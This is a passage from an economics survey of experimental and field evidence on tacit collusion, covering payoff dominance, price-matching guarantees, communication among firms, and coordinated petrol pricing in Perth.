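Firms may fail to reach a high price because they have trouble identifying it or because they fear being undercut. Abbink and Brandts (2006), in *Collusion in growing and shrinking markets*, removed the first difficulty by having pairs of firms sell to buyers who wanted the same quantity at any price up to a limit and nothing above it. The limit was obviously the best price for both firms.

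In one version of the experiment, demand grew at a constant rate. In the other, it shrank along the same path in reverse. The standard theory of repeated games says that growth makes collusion easier, because a firm that undercuts today gives up larger profits tomorrow. If two firms have constant unit costs and profits grow by a factor g each period, the usual condition becomes

δ × g ≥ ½.

With a discount factor δ of 0.6, firms can sustain the collusive price if profits grow by a quarter each period, since 0.6 × 1.25 is 0.75. If profits shrink by a fifth each period, the product is only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and collusion fails.

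The participants instead colluded significantly more when demand was shrinking. Abbink and Brandts suggest that the prospect of profits soon disappearing discouraged firms from undercutting. A pair in a shrinking market makes most of its money early, so a price war at the start is very expensive and leaves little time to recover. A pair in a growing market can learn from a bad start while most of its potential profits are still to come.

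This evidence concerns the repeated game, and it shows that the standard condition for collusion can predict behaviour poorly even when firms easily find the best price. The condition identifies when collusion is possible but leaves out how firms come to trust each other, which may depend more on the stakes in the first few rounds than on profits in the distant future.

### Price-matching promises

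Shops' promises to match any lower price create a wide range of one-shot equilibria, even when products are identical and unit costs are constant.

Suppose two firms have unit costs of 2, demand is 10 − p, and each firm promises to match the other's price. Every buyer then pays the lower of the two posted prices, and the firms share the market. If both post 6 and one then cuts its price to 5.90, its rival's customers also pay 5.90 and have no reason to switch. The firm that cut its price earns slightly less than before, whereas without the promises its profit would almost double.

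The same is true at any shared price from 2 to 6. A price cut applies to the whole market and reduces both firms' profits. A price increase changes nothing, because the firm has to match its rival's lower price. Every price from unit cost to the monopoly price is therefore an equilibrium. Prices above 6 are not equilibria, because a firm would gain by cutting its price towards 6 even if its rival matched the cut.

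In *Price-Matching Guarantees and Equilibrium Selection in a Homogenous Product Market*, Dugar (2007) tested experimentally which of these equilibria sellers choose. He found that price-matching guarantees helped sellers collude and largely solved the selection problem. This result clearly favors the equilibrium that all firms prefer, but the experiment is an easier test than Abbink and Brandts's market. One firm's profit when each firm can post a price of 4 or 6 shows why.

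| | Rival posts 4 | Rival posts 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm posts 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Firm posts 6 | 6 | 8 |

A firm that posts 6 loses nothing if its rival posts 4, because it matches the lower price and keeps half the buyers, and it gains 2 if the rival also posts 6. It should therefore post the higher price however little it trusts its rival. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both predict the higher price here, so we can't tell from Dugar's result which one the sellers followed.

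Players coordinated just as easily in the minimum-effort game when the experimenters removed the cost of effort. In both cases, people reached the outcome they all preferred once aiming for it was no longer risky. Firms can remove that risk themselves by promising to match competitors' prices.

*Are Low-Price Compromises Collusion Guarantees?* found similar results under different conditions, in experiments where two firms sold differentiated products. When the market rules imposed price matching, prices converged quickly and fully to the collusive level. When firms could choose whether to promise price matching, almost all did, and prices came very close to that level. The second result is more relevant to real shops, which usually can't force their rivals to make such a promise.

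Cost differences between firms weaken the effect of price-matching guarantees. Mago and Pate, in *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees*, found that the guarantees raised prices significantly when two firms had equal costs. When costs were unequal, firms offered the guarantees less often, average prices were lower and prices moved more slowly towards the collusive level. The size of the cost difference affected how well the guarantees worked.

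The size of a firm's cost advantage might matter because a firm with a large advantage may prefer to undercut its rival rather than share the market at a high price supported by price matching. For example, if a firm with unit costs of 2 shares the market at a price of 6, it earns 8. If its rival's unit costs are 3, the firm could drive the rival out by charging just under 3, but it would earn only about 7, so it gains more from sharing. If the rival's costs are 4, the firm could charge just under 4 and earn almost 12.

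The theory also assumes that customers can claim the lower price without any trouble. Suppose instead that making a claim takes time and effort that a customer values at 0.20. If one firm charges 6 and the other charges 5.90, a customer who buys from the first firm and makes a claim pays 5.90 but also bears the 0.20, so it is easier to buy from the second firm. Undercutting then wins every buyer again, and firms again have a reason to undercut each other until price falls to cost.

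Price matching also has less effect when firms choose how much to produce as well as what to charge. A promise to match prices deters a rival from cutting its price, but the rival can still produce more. *Output Decisions and Price Matching* predicts the same outcome as Cournot's model, in which firms compete on quantity, and an experiment confirmed this. With unit costs of 2 and demand of 10 − p, two such firms would make 2.67 units each and the price would be 4.67, below the monopoly price of 6. The same paper finds that price matching benefits consumers when there are many firms.

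Shops that sell many products may offer price-matching promises for another reason. *The price-matching dilemma* analyses stores that would like to charge a lot for branded goods so that customers switch to the stores' more profitable generic versions. A promise to match rivals' prices on the brands attracts shoppers by assuring them that those prices will stay low. If shoppers respond strongly enough, every store makes the promise, although all would earn more if none did. A price-matching promise is therefore poor evidence of collusion on its own.

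Field studies have trouble settling the matter because, as Mago and Pate point out, researchers can't easily tell what shops would have charged without the promises. They usually have to compare different shops that made different promises at different times. An experimenter can run the same market with and without the promises. But laboratory markets usually leave out the trouble of making claims and the other goods shops sell, both of which could change the result.

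### Auctions that tested payoff dominance

Kwasnica and Sherstyuk designed their auctions to test payoff dominance. The bidders were buyers, so they wanted low prices, but they faced the same choice between competing and holding back. Each session offered two items at the same time in separate auctions with rising bids, and the bidders could communicate only through their bids.

In one of their examples, the first bidder values item A at 38 and item B at 8, and the second values them at 36 and 29. If both bid up to their values, the first bidder wins A at 36 and the second wins B at 8, for gains of 2 and 21. In the collusive equilibrium, each bidder starts with the item it values most, which is A for both. When the price of A reaches 8, the second bidder switches to B, because it would gain 28 by winning B at 1 but only 27 by winning A at 9. Bidding then stops. The first bidder gains 30 and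 the second gains 28, which is more than either gains by competing.

If either bidder bids on the other's item, both immediately return to competitive bidding. This threat can make the collusive outcome an equilibrium of a single auction, provided there are two bidders and their values meet certain conditions.

Collusion does not make both bidders better off in every auction. In another example, the first bidder values the items at 96 and 72, and the second values them at 6 and 54. Under competition, the first bidder wins both items and gains 108, while the second gains nothing. Under collusion, they win one item each and gain 95 and 53, so the first bidder is worse off. Such bidders can agree that collusion is better only by comparing their expected gains over many auctions.

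The experiment repeated the auctions, which allowed other kinds of collusion. These help bidders most when owning both items brings a bonus. If the bonus is 50 in the first example, competition leaves the second bidder with both items and a gain of 19, and the first with nothing. If the two take turns buying both items at a price of 1 each, the first gains 94 and the second 113 on their turns, or 47 and 56.50 per auction on average. If they divided the items in each auction, neither would get the bonus.

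Pairs of bidders often reached collusive outcomes, both without a bonus and with a moderate one. Without a bonus, most bidders used strategies like the one in which each signals its preferred item. With a bonus, they often took turns, which paid more. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk regard this as strong evidence for payoff dominance. It is stronger evidence than collusion alone would be, because bidders had several ways to collude and often chose the more profitable one.

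As in Abbink and Brandts's market, success depended on having only two bidders. Some bonus sizes made collusion less likely, which the theory did not predict.

Rising bids make cooperation safer for bidders than for firms that set prices simultaneously. A bidder can start with a low bid on one item and wait. If the other bidder competes, the first can resume bidding within the same auction and has lost little. A firm that posts a high price in a Bertrand market learns about a lower one only after it has lost its customers. The auctions therefore show that pairs can find complicated and profitable arrangements when trying them carries little risk, but they are weaker evidence about firms that must set prices without seeing their rivals' prices.

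Real bidders have used similar signals. In US radio licence auctions, some firms used the last three digits of their bids as codes to identify themselves or to name a market where they would retaliate. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk recount that the regulator fined Mercury PCS $650,000 in 1997 for doing so.

### Known costs and lasting partners

Kwasnica and Sherstyuk give a good reason to study these questions in a laboratory. In a real auction, low bids may come from collusion or from bidders who don't want the items very much, and an outsider can't tell which. High prices are similarly ambiguous when an industry's costs are unknown. Abbink and Brandts could recognise 24 as the no-loss price only because they had chosen the costs.

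Fixed groups resemble real industries, but they make it hard to separate trust between rivals from fear of retaliation. Changing partners after every round would remove most of that fear. Pairs of firms with convex costs might then stop charging high prices, just as pairs in the minimum-effort game coordinated less well when matched with strangers. But their prices would be better evidence of which equilibrium firms select in the one-shot game.

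The participants in these experiments are usually students playing for small sums. Professional managers may be better at recognising a profitable price, or more cautious with a large business than a student is with a few dollars. A price of 24 is attractive because lower prices risk a loss, but experimenters rarely make participants pay losses with their own money. A real firm that had to serve a whole market below cost could go bankrupt, so it might avoid such prices more than the participants did.

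Real managers also have to work out for themselves the payoffs that an experimenter can print in a table. To find its no-loss price, a firm would have to know what it would cost to serve every buyer in the market, perhaps three or four times its usual output. Few firms have ever produced that much. They are more likely to know their current costs and their rivals' recent prices, so they can more easily copy a price or keep an old one than calculate the equivalent of 24.

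## Laboratory markets where high prices depend on repetition

When products are identical and every unit costs the same to make, even the best equilibrium of the one-shot game earns firms almost nothing. They can sustain higher prices only through repeated play, where payoff dominance selects the monopoly price if they are patient enough. Experiments with these markets show how often people reach that price and why they sometimes don't.

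### Competing against strangers

In *Price competition and market concentration* (2000), Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy ran a price game in which participants in groups of two, three or four each chose a whole number from 2 to 100. Whoever chose the lowest number earned that amount, players who tied for lowest split it, and everyone else earned nothing. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody could punish or reward a particular rival later.

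The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 2. If two players both choose 3, each gets 1.50, but either could get 2 by choosing 2 instead. The lowest number is 2 because a firm in Bertrand's own model loses nothing by charging more than cost. *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* (Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues, 2024) notes that experimenters often leave a gap between cost and the lowest price to avoid this.

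Winning numbers stayed well above 2 with two players but came close to 2 with three or four once participants had some experience. Later experiments found the same pattern. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) reports that without communication, prices above the one-shot equilibrium are common with two sellers and very rare with more.

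The equilibrium is the same for two players as for four, so it can't explain the difference, but uncertainty about what rivals will choose can. Suppose a player thinks each rival is equally likely to choose any number up to 100. The number with the highest expected payoff is then 100/n, where n is the number of players, which gives 50 for two players, 33 for three and 25 for four. If players come to expect rivals to choose only up to that number, the best choice falls to 25, 11 and 6. Prices fall in every group, but faster when there are more rivals. This reasoning explains a slow decline between two players, but not a price that stays high permanently.

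Goodwill may also hold prices up. In the experiment by Hinloopen and colleagues, pairs competed once in one market and once in a second, then got new opponents. In the second market, 40 percent of prices were above the competitive level, although retaliation was impossible. When the experimenters let the pairs make a binding price agreement in the first market, that share rose to 63 percent. The increase came from participants who cared at least moderately about other people's earnings. It disappeared when participants faced someone new in the second market, which suggests that they were returning a favour to a particular person. With three firms, the agreements did not raise prices in the second market overall.

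To keep prices high in these markets, firms must be willing to pass up the profit from undercutting, settle on the same price and trust one another to keep to it. Some experiments reshuffle the groups, which removes the fear of retaliation, so firms that still don't undercut must be acting out of goodwill or by mistake. Others keep the groups together and make the best price obvious or let firms discuss it. This helps to show whether firms fail to keep prices high because they can't agree on a price or because they don't trust each other.

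### How much the future has to matter

In the standard theory of repeated games, it makes no difference how far firms' discount factor exceeds the critical level needed to sustain a high price. Economists still often treat a lower critical level as a sign of more stable collusion. Bruttel (2009), in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, tested whether they are right.

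Her pairs of firms had no production costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 10. They took turns, so each firm could change its price only every second round. The best shared price was 5, which earned each firm 25 a round. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had shown that when firms alternate moves, both charging the monopoly price is the only equilibrium left if firms reject any equilibrium that is worse for both than another. Payoff dominance therefore predicts a price of 5 throughout.

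A firm that cuts its price from 5 to 4 earns 48 in that round. Its rival's best response is to cut to 1, which leaves the first firm with nothing. The first firm then returns to 5 and earns nothing for another round, before the rival also returns to 5. Over the three rounds it earns 48 instead of 75, a loss of 27. In a second version of the market, the firm with the higher price received a small payment, so the first firm earned 48, 7 and 10 over the same three rounds and lost only 10. This raised the critical discount factor from 0.58 to 0.78. Participants received all their earnings at the end of the session, so Bruttel took their actual discount factor to be 1, above both thresholds.

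Undercutting was more common when it cost less. In the first 33 rounds, pairs broke off established cooperation 0.68 times on average in the first version and 1.50 times in the second. Bruttel concentrated on these rounds because many participants said they became bored later, but the difference also held over all 50 rounds.

Other measures give weaker support. Cooperation lasted 11.5 rounds on average in the first version and 8.7 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average prices were similar because price wars ended sooner in the second version, where they were less damaging. Quicker recoveries also gave pairs more chances to break off cooperation again, which inflates the count of breakdowns in that version. The margin above the threshold seems to affect how often collusion breaks down, but this experiment gives little evidence that it changes what buyers pay.

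Participants were usually willing to cooperate. When they faced a price of 5, they matched it in 76 percent of cases and cut to 4 in 23 percent. Restoring a high price was harder. After a price of 1, only 12 percent went straight back to 5, while 65 percent stayed at 1. Whoever raises the price first gives up a round's sales and has to trust the other firm to follow.

### Two firms left to find a price

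In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had fixed groups of participants, acting as firms, set prices simultaneously. The firms had no production costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 100. There were 300 buyers, each willing to pay up to 100 for one unit. The firm with the lowest price served all of them, and firms tied at that price split the sales. The best one-shot equilibrium is a price of 2 with two firms and 1 with more, while the joint-profit maximum is 100. The profit-gain index is therefore almost exactly the average price divided by 100.

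Without communication, pairs averaged 50.4, about half of full collusion, but the firms were not sharing a high price. No pair reached a market price of 100, and the price was 99 in only 2 percent of periods. Pairs almost never settled on the best price, even though it was very obvious and each firm in a fixed pair had good reason to keep to it.

*Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets* (Fonseca and Normann, 2013) offers another way to interpret such averages. In this experiment, each firm had limited capacity, and any buyers it couldn't serve went to its rival. Suppose two firms can each make 175 units for the 300 buyers. A firm that charges 100 while its rival charges less still sells 125 units and earns 12,500. If it undercuts its rival, it sells all 175 units, but it earns more than 12,500 only at prices above about 71. Firms that always respond to their rival's last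 price will therefore undercut each other from 100 down to about 71, jump back to 100 and start again, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle.

The price over such a cycle averages about 86, even without collusion. If each firm has a capacity of 250, the cycle runs from 100 down to 20 and averages 60. If either firm can serve the whole market, it runs from 100 to 0 and averages 50, close to what pairs charged in the 2012 experiment. Prices in those pairs also varied widely, as they would in a cycle, but some pairs averaged much more than others, so cycling probably isn't the whole explanation.

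In the capacity experiment, cycles predicted average prices better than the one-shot equilibrium did. Fonseca and Normann note that payoff dominance would select a price of 100 if firms were patient enough. They found some attempts at collusion in markets with two firms, none in markets with three, and no group that kept to one high price for long. An economist who saw only the average prices could easily mistake cycling for collusion.

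Changing what happens when prices tie can make it more profitable for firms to charge the same price. Orland (2025), in *Sharing rules in Bertrand duopolies with increasing returns*, studied pairs of firms whose average cost fell as they produced more. At price p, buyers wanted 17 − p units, and a firm that produced anything paid a fixed cost of 25 plus 1 for each unit. In some markets, firms that charged the same price split the buyers equally, and both paid the fixed cost. In others, a random draw gave all the buyers to one of the tied firms, so only that firm paid it.

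At a shared price of 8.75, each firm earns about 7 if they split the buyers equally and an average of 19.5 if a draw picks which one sells. A firm that undercuts earns almost 39 under either rule. Undercutting therefore multiplies profit by more than five under equal sharing but only doubles expected profit under the draw. In the indefinitely repeated version of the game, the critical discount factor is about 0.80 with equal sharing and 0.52 with the draw, so Orland expected higher prices with the draw.

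| Average per pair | Equal sharing | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 5.34 | 4.89 |
| Periods with equal prices, out of 40 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Periods with both prices at 8.75 or 9 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Periods spent taking turns at 8.75 and 9 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

With the draw, firms matched each other's prices twice as often, but market prices were no higher. Many of the matches were near 3, the one-shot equilibrium price. The draw made ties more attractive at every price, so it gave firms no particular reason to tie at a high one. Under equal sharing, taking turns to undercut has an advantage over a tie, because only one firm pays the fixed cost in each period. Some pairs discovered this advantage, but most neither took turns nor tied.

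### What talking adds

In the second part of the 2012 experiment, Fonseca and Normann let the firms in each group exchange nonbinding typed messages for a minute before every pricing decision. The table shows average prices after the first five periods of each part.

| Number of firms | Price without talk | Price with talk | Gain from talk | Share of periods with talk in which all charged 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
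| Two | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 | 61% |
| Four | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 75% |
| Six | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 24% |
| Eight | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 12% |

Prices rose in all 24 markets, which is strong evidence against using payoff dominance to predict what firms do without talking. After the twentieth period, each part continued with probability 5/6, so a firm could expect six more periods, counting the current one. Four firms that share a price of 100 each earn 7,500 a period, or 45,000 over six periods, while undercutting at 99 earns 29,700 once. A price of 100 is therefore an equilibrium for four firms with or without talk, and it is the best one for all of them, but without talk they charged 6.

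Talk helped four firms most. Two firms had less to gain because they already earned about half the maximum without talking. Eight firms earned almost nothing without talking, but they found agreements harder to maintain. Four firms kept a shared price of 100 for 16 periods on average, compared with fewer than 4 for eight firms. The peak at four firms is uncertain, however, because there were only six markets of each size. The difference in gains between two and four firms falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the differences between two firms and the larger groups could well be chance.

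If real firms also gain most from talking in medium-sized groups, that could help explain why cartel records don't match the theoretical prediction that collusion becomes rarer as the number of firms grows. Two firms may earn enough without a cartel that the risk of a fine isn't worth taking. Fonseca and Normann illustrated this with a fine equal in value to raising the price by 50. Four-firm markets were then the most likely to gain more from talking than the fine would cost.

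With eight firms, talk raised the average price to 55, which is surprising because self-interested firms could not sustain a shared price of 100 in equilibrium. At that price, each firm would earn 3,750 a period, or 22,500 over six expected periods, which is less than the 29,700 it could earn by undercutting once. Prices fell over time, so some of the increase might not have lasted.

In their messages, firms usually proposed a price of 100 immediately, and 14 of the 24 groups charged it in the first period in which they could talk. Five groups instead took turns, with one firm charging 99 and the others 100. In theory this requires slightly more patience than all charging the same price, but no firm broke such an arrangement. Firms may have found it easier to wait for a turn than to resist undercutting in every period.

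Talk also helped firms recover after one of them cheated. In one pair, a firm that had undercut its rival apologised and offered to charge 100 next time while the rival charged 99. In 19 cases, a firm broke a shared price of 100 by charging 99, and in 8 of them the group still kept the price at 99 or above in the next period. These firms often chose to forgive cheating, although the theory of repeated games relies on punishment to prevent it.

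Forgiving a price cut was risky. One group of eight charged 100 for twelve periods before a member cut to 99. Others threatened a price war, the member apologised, and the group agreed to continue. Someone undercut in each of the next three periods, and then two firms cut their price to zero. The price averaged 38 over the remaining seven periods. By then the threats probably no longer deterred cheating, because the group had let earlier cheating pass.

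### After the talking stops

Fonseca and Normann also ran six four-firm markets in the opposite order, letting firms talk in the first part but not the second. They averaged 89 while they could talk and 67 afterwards. Firms that had never talked averaged 6. Practice alone doesn't explain the difference, because four-firm groups that played both parts without talk averaged 3 in the first and 6 in the second.

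When communication stopped, the firms still knew which price they had agreed on and had seen their rivals keep to it. Hinloopen and colleagues cite an experiment by Subhasish Chowdhury and Carsten Crede in which the effect of earlier communication disappeared once participants faced new rivals. Those participants would still have known the best price, so trust in particular rivals, or a shared understanding with them, seems to have mattered more.

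Prices drifted down after talk stopped, so the effect may fade over a longer period. While it lasts, it can mislead courts that estimate a cartel's damage by comparing prices before and after the cartel broke up. In this experiment, that method would give an overcharge of 22, while a comparison with firms that had never talked gives 83.

### Threats, promises and reproaches

Free conversation mixes proposals, promises, threats and complaints. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, designed a game that shows which of these matter. Pairs chose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods, then changed partners.

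If both firms charge the high price throughout, each earns 60 in the first period and 120 in the second, or 180 in total. A firm that cuts to the medium price in the first period earns 114 instead of 60. In the second period, the firms are in equilibrium if both charge the same price, whether low, medium or high. Whether the first-period cut raises a firm's total profit therefore depends on which equilibrium follows.

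| Both firms' second-period price after a cut | Total for the firm that cut | Total for keeping to the high price |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 144 | 180 |
| Medium | 204 | 180 |
| High | 234 | 180 |

Only the threat of a low price prevents cheating. Payoff dominance undermines that threat, as in the earlier two-period example with convex costs. If firms can talk again between the periods, they should therefore agree to forgive cheating, and collusion should fail.

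Without communication, participants colluded in the first period, but collusion soon collapsed. When the experimenters let participants send only a fixed message about the price they intended to charge, collusion rose briefly and collapsed again. Adding fixed messages about punishment didn't help, because participants threatened punishments too mild to make cheating unprofitable. Open conversation before the game worked better. Collusion started high, declined for a while and then recovered.

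The most effective messages were threats severe enough to make cheating unprofitable. Cooper and Kühn estimate that sending one lowered a participant's probability of cheating by 40 percent and receiving one lowered it by 26 percent. Promises to be trustworthy lowered the sender's probability of cheating by 19 percent but did not lower the receiver's. This partly fits Aumann's objection that a cheater would make the same promise. Receivers had good reason to be cautious, although participants who made promises did cheat less.

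Contrary to the theory of renegotiation, collusion was highest, and never declined, when participants could also talk between the two periods. They did try to avoid costly punishments, and cheaters lost less money than in the other versions with communication. But the people they had cheated also used the second conversation to reproach them, often and enthusiastically. These reproaches seem to have deterred cheating without reducing the profits of those who made them. Firms run by people who know each other may have a similar means of enforcement, which the standard calculations omit because they include only profits.

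Harrington and colleagues report that prices in experiments tend to rise when firms must pay to communicate. This is closer to the theory that renegotiation costs make threats believable, but it is hard to reconcile with the success of free conversation between periods. The content of the messages may matter more than their cost, since a brief exchange about prices gives a cheated firm little chance to complain.

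### Announcing a price and discussing one

Firms can announce future prices in public more safely than they can discuss them in private. Harrington and colleagues compared the two practices in markets where buyers wanted 150 − p units at price p. Together, the firms could make 24 units at a cost of 10 each, and any further units cost 54 each. The one-shot equilibrium price was 54 or 55, and joint profit was highest at a price of 102. The same firms competed for at least 40 periods.

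Non-binding price announcements let two identical firms coordinate on a high price. Collusion remained rare with more than two firms. When two firms had different costs, announcements raised prices, but the prices were unstable and the firms showed little sign of coordinating. Open written conversation led to high prices in every type of market, so its advantage over announcements was largest where announcements failed.

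The pairs with different costs failed even though the firms had no reason to disagree about the price. In these pairs, one firm had 18 of the cheap units and the other had 6. If they shared the buyers equally, raising the price from 54 to 102 would increase each firm's profit by 1,152, the same gain as for two identical firms. They may still have disagreed about how to divide the profit, since the low-cost firm would earn 1,944 in total and its rival 1,416. Firms in this experiment could also limit how much they sold, which let them divide the market unequally. Firms can agree on such a division in conversation, but announcing a price does not propose one.

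With three or more identical firms, the price and the division are fairly obvious, so trust is more likely to be the obstacle. Announcing 102 costs nothing, and a firm that plans to undercut can do it just as easily. In conversation, firms can ask questions, make threats and respond to each other's doubts. This evidence suggests that competition authorities have most reason to worry about public price announcements when a market has two similar firms.

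### How much collusion there is overall

*Bertrand colludes more than Cournot* (Suetens and Potters, 2007) compared the degree of collusion in four sets of experiments without communication. The index in the table works like the profit-gain index but uses prices instead of profits. Participants in some markets learned only their rivals' average or total choices, while those in others also learned each rival's choice and profit.

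| Price-setting experiment | Firms | Index with limited information | Index with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouraker and Siegel | 2 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Fouraker and Siegel | 3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Huck, Normann and Oechssler | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Davis | 4 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Altavilla, Luini and Sbriglia | 2 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

The first two rows are for identical products and the others for differentiated ones. Only pairs colluded much, and their results varied widely. The highest index, 0.75, came from a market where the experimenters changed the pairs every round, which counts against the view that collusion depends on meeting the same rival again. When they kept pairs together and gave them full information, the index fell to 0.08. Imitation may be the reason, since participants who can see each other's profits may copy a price cut that leaves both worse off.

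In most comparisons, firms that set prices colluded more than firms that set quantities. Suetens and Potters note that a standard measure of incentives, the gain from cooperating divided by the gain from cheating, predicts the opposite. One possible explanation is that a firm's best price usually rises when its rival's price does, while its best quantity falls when its rival's quantity rises. A firm that tries to cooperate by raising its price therefore gives its rival a reason to raise its price too, whereas a firm that tries to cooperate by producing less gives its rival a reason to produce more.

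*Tacit Collusion* (Engel 2015), the largest summary of this evidence, combines 657 experimental markets from 140 papers on price and quantity competition. On Engel's scale, markets with two firms average 56 percent of full collusion, those with three firms 44 percent, and those with four firms 30 percent. The drop from two firms to four is clear, but the drop from two to three is uncertain once he allows for similarities among markets from the same paper.

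Engel measures these percentages from the competitive price, not from the one-shot equilibrium, so they overstate collusion when the equilibrium price is higher. The two prices are the same when products are identical and unit costs are constant. But in the earlier linear example with differentiated products, the competitive price is 0, the one-shot equilibrium price is 3.33 and the joint-profit maximum is 5, so firms that didn't collude would score 67 percent. An average of 56 percent over many kinds of market therefore doesn't mean that pairs typically get more than halfway from the one-shot equilibrium to the joint-profit maximum.

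Differences within his data are more informative. Free conversation raises the score by about 25 percentage points, and messages limited to prices or quantities raise it by 15. Unequal costs make almost no difference on average. Surprisingly, face-to-face conversation also has no clear effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

Engel also compared different kinds of participants. Business managers scored 21 points higher than students, although this difference isn't statistically reliable once he allows for similarities among results from the same paper. Firms in which several people decided jointly scored 21 points lower than those with a single decision-maker. Large companies usually have experienced managers who decide in groups, so it isn't obvious whether they would collude more or less than the students in most of these experiments.

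## How firms in real markets came to coordinate their prices

An experimenter knows what each price would earn and can prevent firms from meeting in secret. Economists who study a real industry usually have neither advantage, but they can follow the same firms for years and see how prices changed. They can often tell that firms raised prices together. Finding out how the firms settled on the new price is harder, and judging whether they could have sustained a higher one is harder still. Payoff dominance predicts that firms will charge the highest price they can sustain, so a joint price rise supports it only if the firms ended up near that price.

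### A common day for price rises in Perth

The most detailed history comes from petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) uses every station's daily prices from January 2001 to January 2015, about 1.6 million prices at 687 stations. From 2005, BP ran 22 percent of the stations, Caltex 16 percent, and the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths 16 and 14 percent respectively.

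The data come from Fuelwatch, a state programme meant to help drivers compare prices. Each station must submit its next day's price by 2 pm and then charge it for 24 hours from 6 am. The government publishes the prices at 2:30 pm, too late for a rival to change its own. Perth's retailers therefore set prices simultaneously, once a day, and can see all their rivals' past prices, as in the standard repeated game.

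Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles. Stations raised their prices by about 11 cents a litre in one day, then cut them a little at a time until the next jump. Before April 2009, the jumps came on any day of the week, and the average cycle length ranged from one week to five. Within about a year, nearly all the jumps came on Thursdays. From March 2010, the large chains also began to cut their prices by exactly 2 cents a day between jumps. Once retailers followed both rules, they only had to settle how high to raise prices on Thursday.

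BP had led the market for years, restarting the price cycle whenever an oil shock or a new competitor interrupted it. In April 2009 it restarted the cycle by raising prices across its network on Wednesdays, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex moved its increases to Friday and the other rivals did the same. BP kept to Wednesday for four more months, although this left its prices 10 to 15 percent above its rivals' for two days a week. In December it also switched to Friday, and without a leader the cycle became unstable.

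BP restored coordination in March 2010 by delaying its price increases by a day for one week. It raised no prices on Wednesday, then raised them at 38 stations on Thursday. The next week, BP went back to raising prices first, on Wednesday, but at only some of its stations, and Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised theirs on Thursday.

About ten weeks later, BP again skipped its Wednesday increase. This time BP and Caltex raised prices on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. They evidently still needed BP to go first, and BP resumed its Wednesday increases the following week. It skipped Wednesday five more times before August 2012, when it stopped leading altogether. By then all four chains were raising their prices on Thursday without waiting for a signal.

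Byrne and de Roos interpret the skipped Wednesdays as experiments. Each interrupted a settled routine for a single week, and changes in costs or the wider economy do not predict their timing.

Over time, BP led price increases with fewer stations, which put fewer of its sales at risk. Its whole network raised prices first in 2009, but only 12 to 16 stations did in January 2011, and usually ten or fewer in 2012. From 2011 it also changed the leading stations every four weeks, perhaps so that no station would become known for high prices. In Bruttel's experiment, few firms were willing to be the first to restore a high price after a price war, but a chain with many stations can do so while risking sales at only a few of them.

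This gives a large firm an advantage as a leader. Byrne and de Roos conclude that a merger that creates one dominant firm can help an industry coordinate too, although competition authorities usually worry about mergers that make firms more alike.

### Five years of rising margins

BP's leading stations also gave rivals a price to copy. Until August 2012, the Wednesday price at these stations equalled each large rival's typical Thursday price in at least 90 percent of weeks. BP could therefore raise prices across the market by raising its own on Wednesday. Between March 2010 and July 2012, it increased these stations' margin over wholesale cost from 14.2 to 17 cents.

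If a station exactly followed the rule of cutting 2 cents a day, its margin fell by 12 cents between one Thursday and the following Wednesday, however high it had started. Each extra cent added on Thursday therefore raised the margin by a cent on every day of that week. Before 2010, by contrast, stations had kept cutting until their prices were close to cost.

After BP stopped leading, the chains matched each other less exactly, but 91 percent of their Thursday prices were still within 2 cents of the median. Stations corrected their mistakes the next day. For example, a station that had charged 2 cents too much on Thursday typically cut its price by 4 cents on Friday instead of 2. A chain could therefore try a slightly higher price at little risk, and Thursday margins rose from about 16 cents in August 2012 to 19 cents in January 2015.

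The average margin over the whole week rose from 4.85 cents before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Part of this increase occurred throughout Australia. After allowing for the trend in other cities, Byrne and de Roos estimate that Perth's margin rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents, or 19 to 64 percent, depending on the years they include.

There is little doubt that Perth's retailers raised their prices together, and the record shows fairly clearly how they settled on Thursday increases and 2-cent cuts. Byrne and de Roos can't rule out phone calls or other direct contact, but the rivals adapted gradually and at different speeds, which would be strange if they had already agreed in private.

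The history fits payoff dominance less well, because the retailers moved to a more profitable equilibrium but there is no sign that they ever reached the most profitable one. Byrne and de Roos report no major change in market structure, demand or policy between 2009 and 2015, yet margins rose for most of that time. If the retailers could sustain a Thursday margin of 19 cents in 2015, they could probably have sustained more than 14 cents in 2010. They also kept cutting prices every week, although they would presumably have earned more by charging Thursday's price all week.

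Firms can also agree that prices should rise but disagree about who should gain most. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers who bargained over their shares of the profit through their prices, making offers and counteroffers. They fought several kinds of price war over three years without settling the dispute. The leading firms then changed the pattern of pricing so they could signal prices to each other, and profits grew steadily for all of them. Payoff dominance can't resolve such a dispute, because each way of dividing the profit is best for a different firm.

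Rules about when firms may change their prices can make it easier for them to coordinate. UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports Byrne's comparison of Perth with Melbourne, where the retailers' dispute lasted most of five years. Melbourne's retailers could gain an advantage by changing prices earlier or later in the day than their rivals. Fuelwatch prevented this in Perth by allowing retailers only one price a day, and Byrne thinks this is why they reached their new pattern much faster.

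### Legal ceilings as ready-made prices

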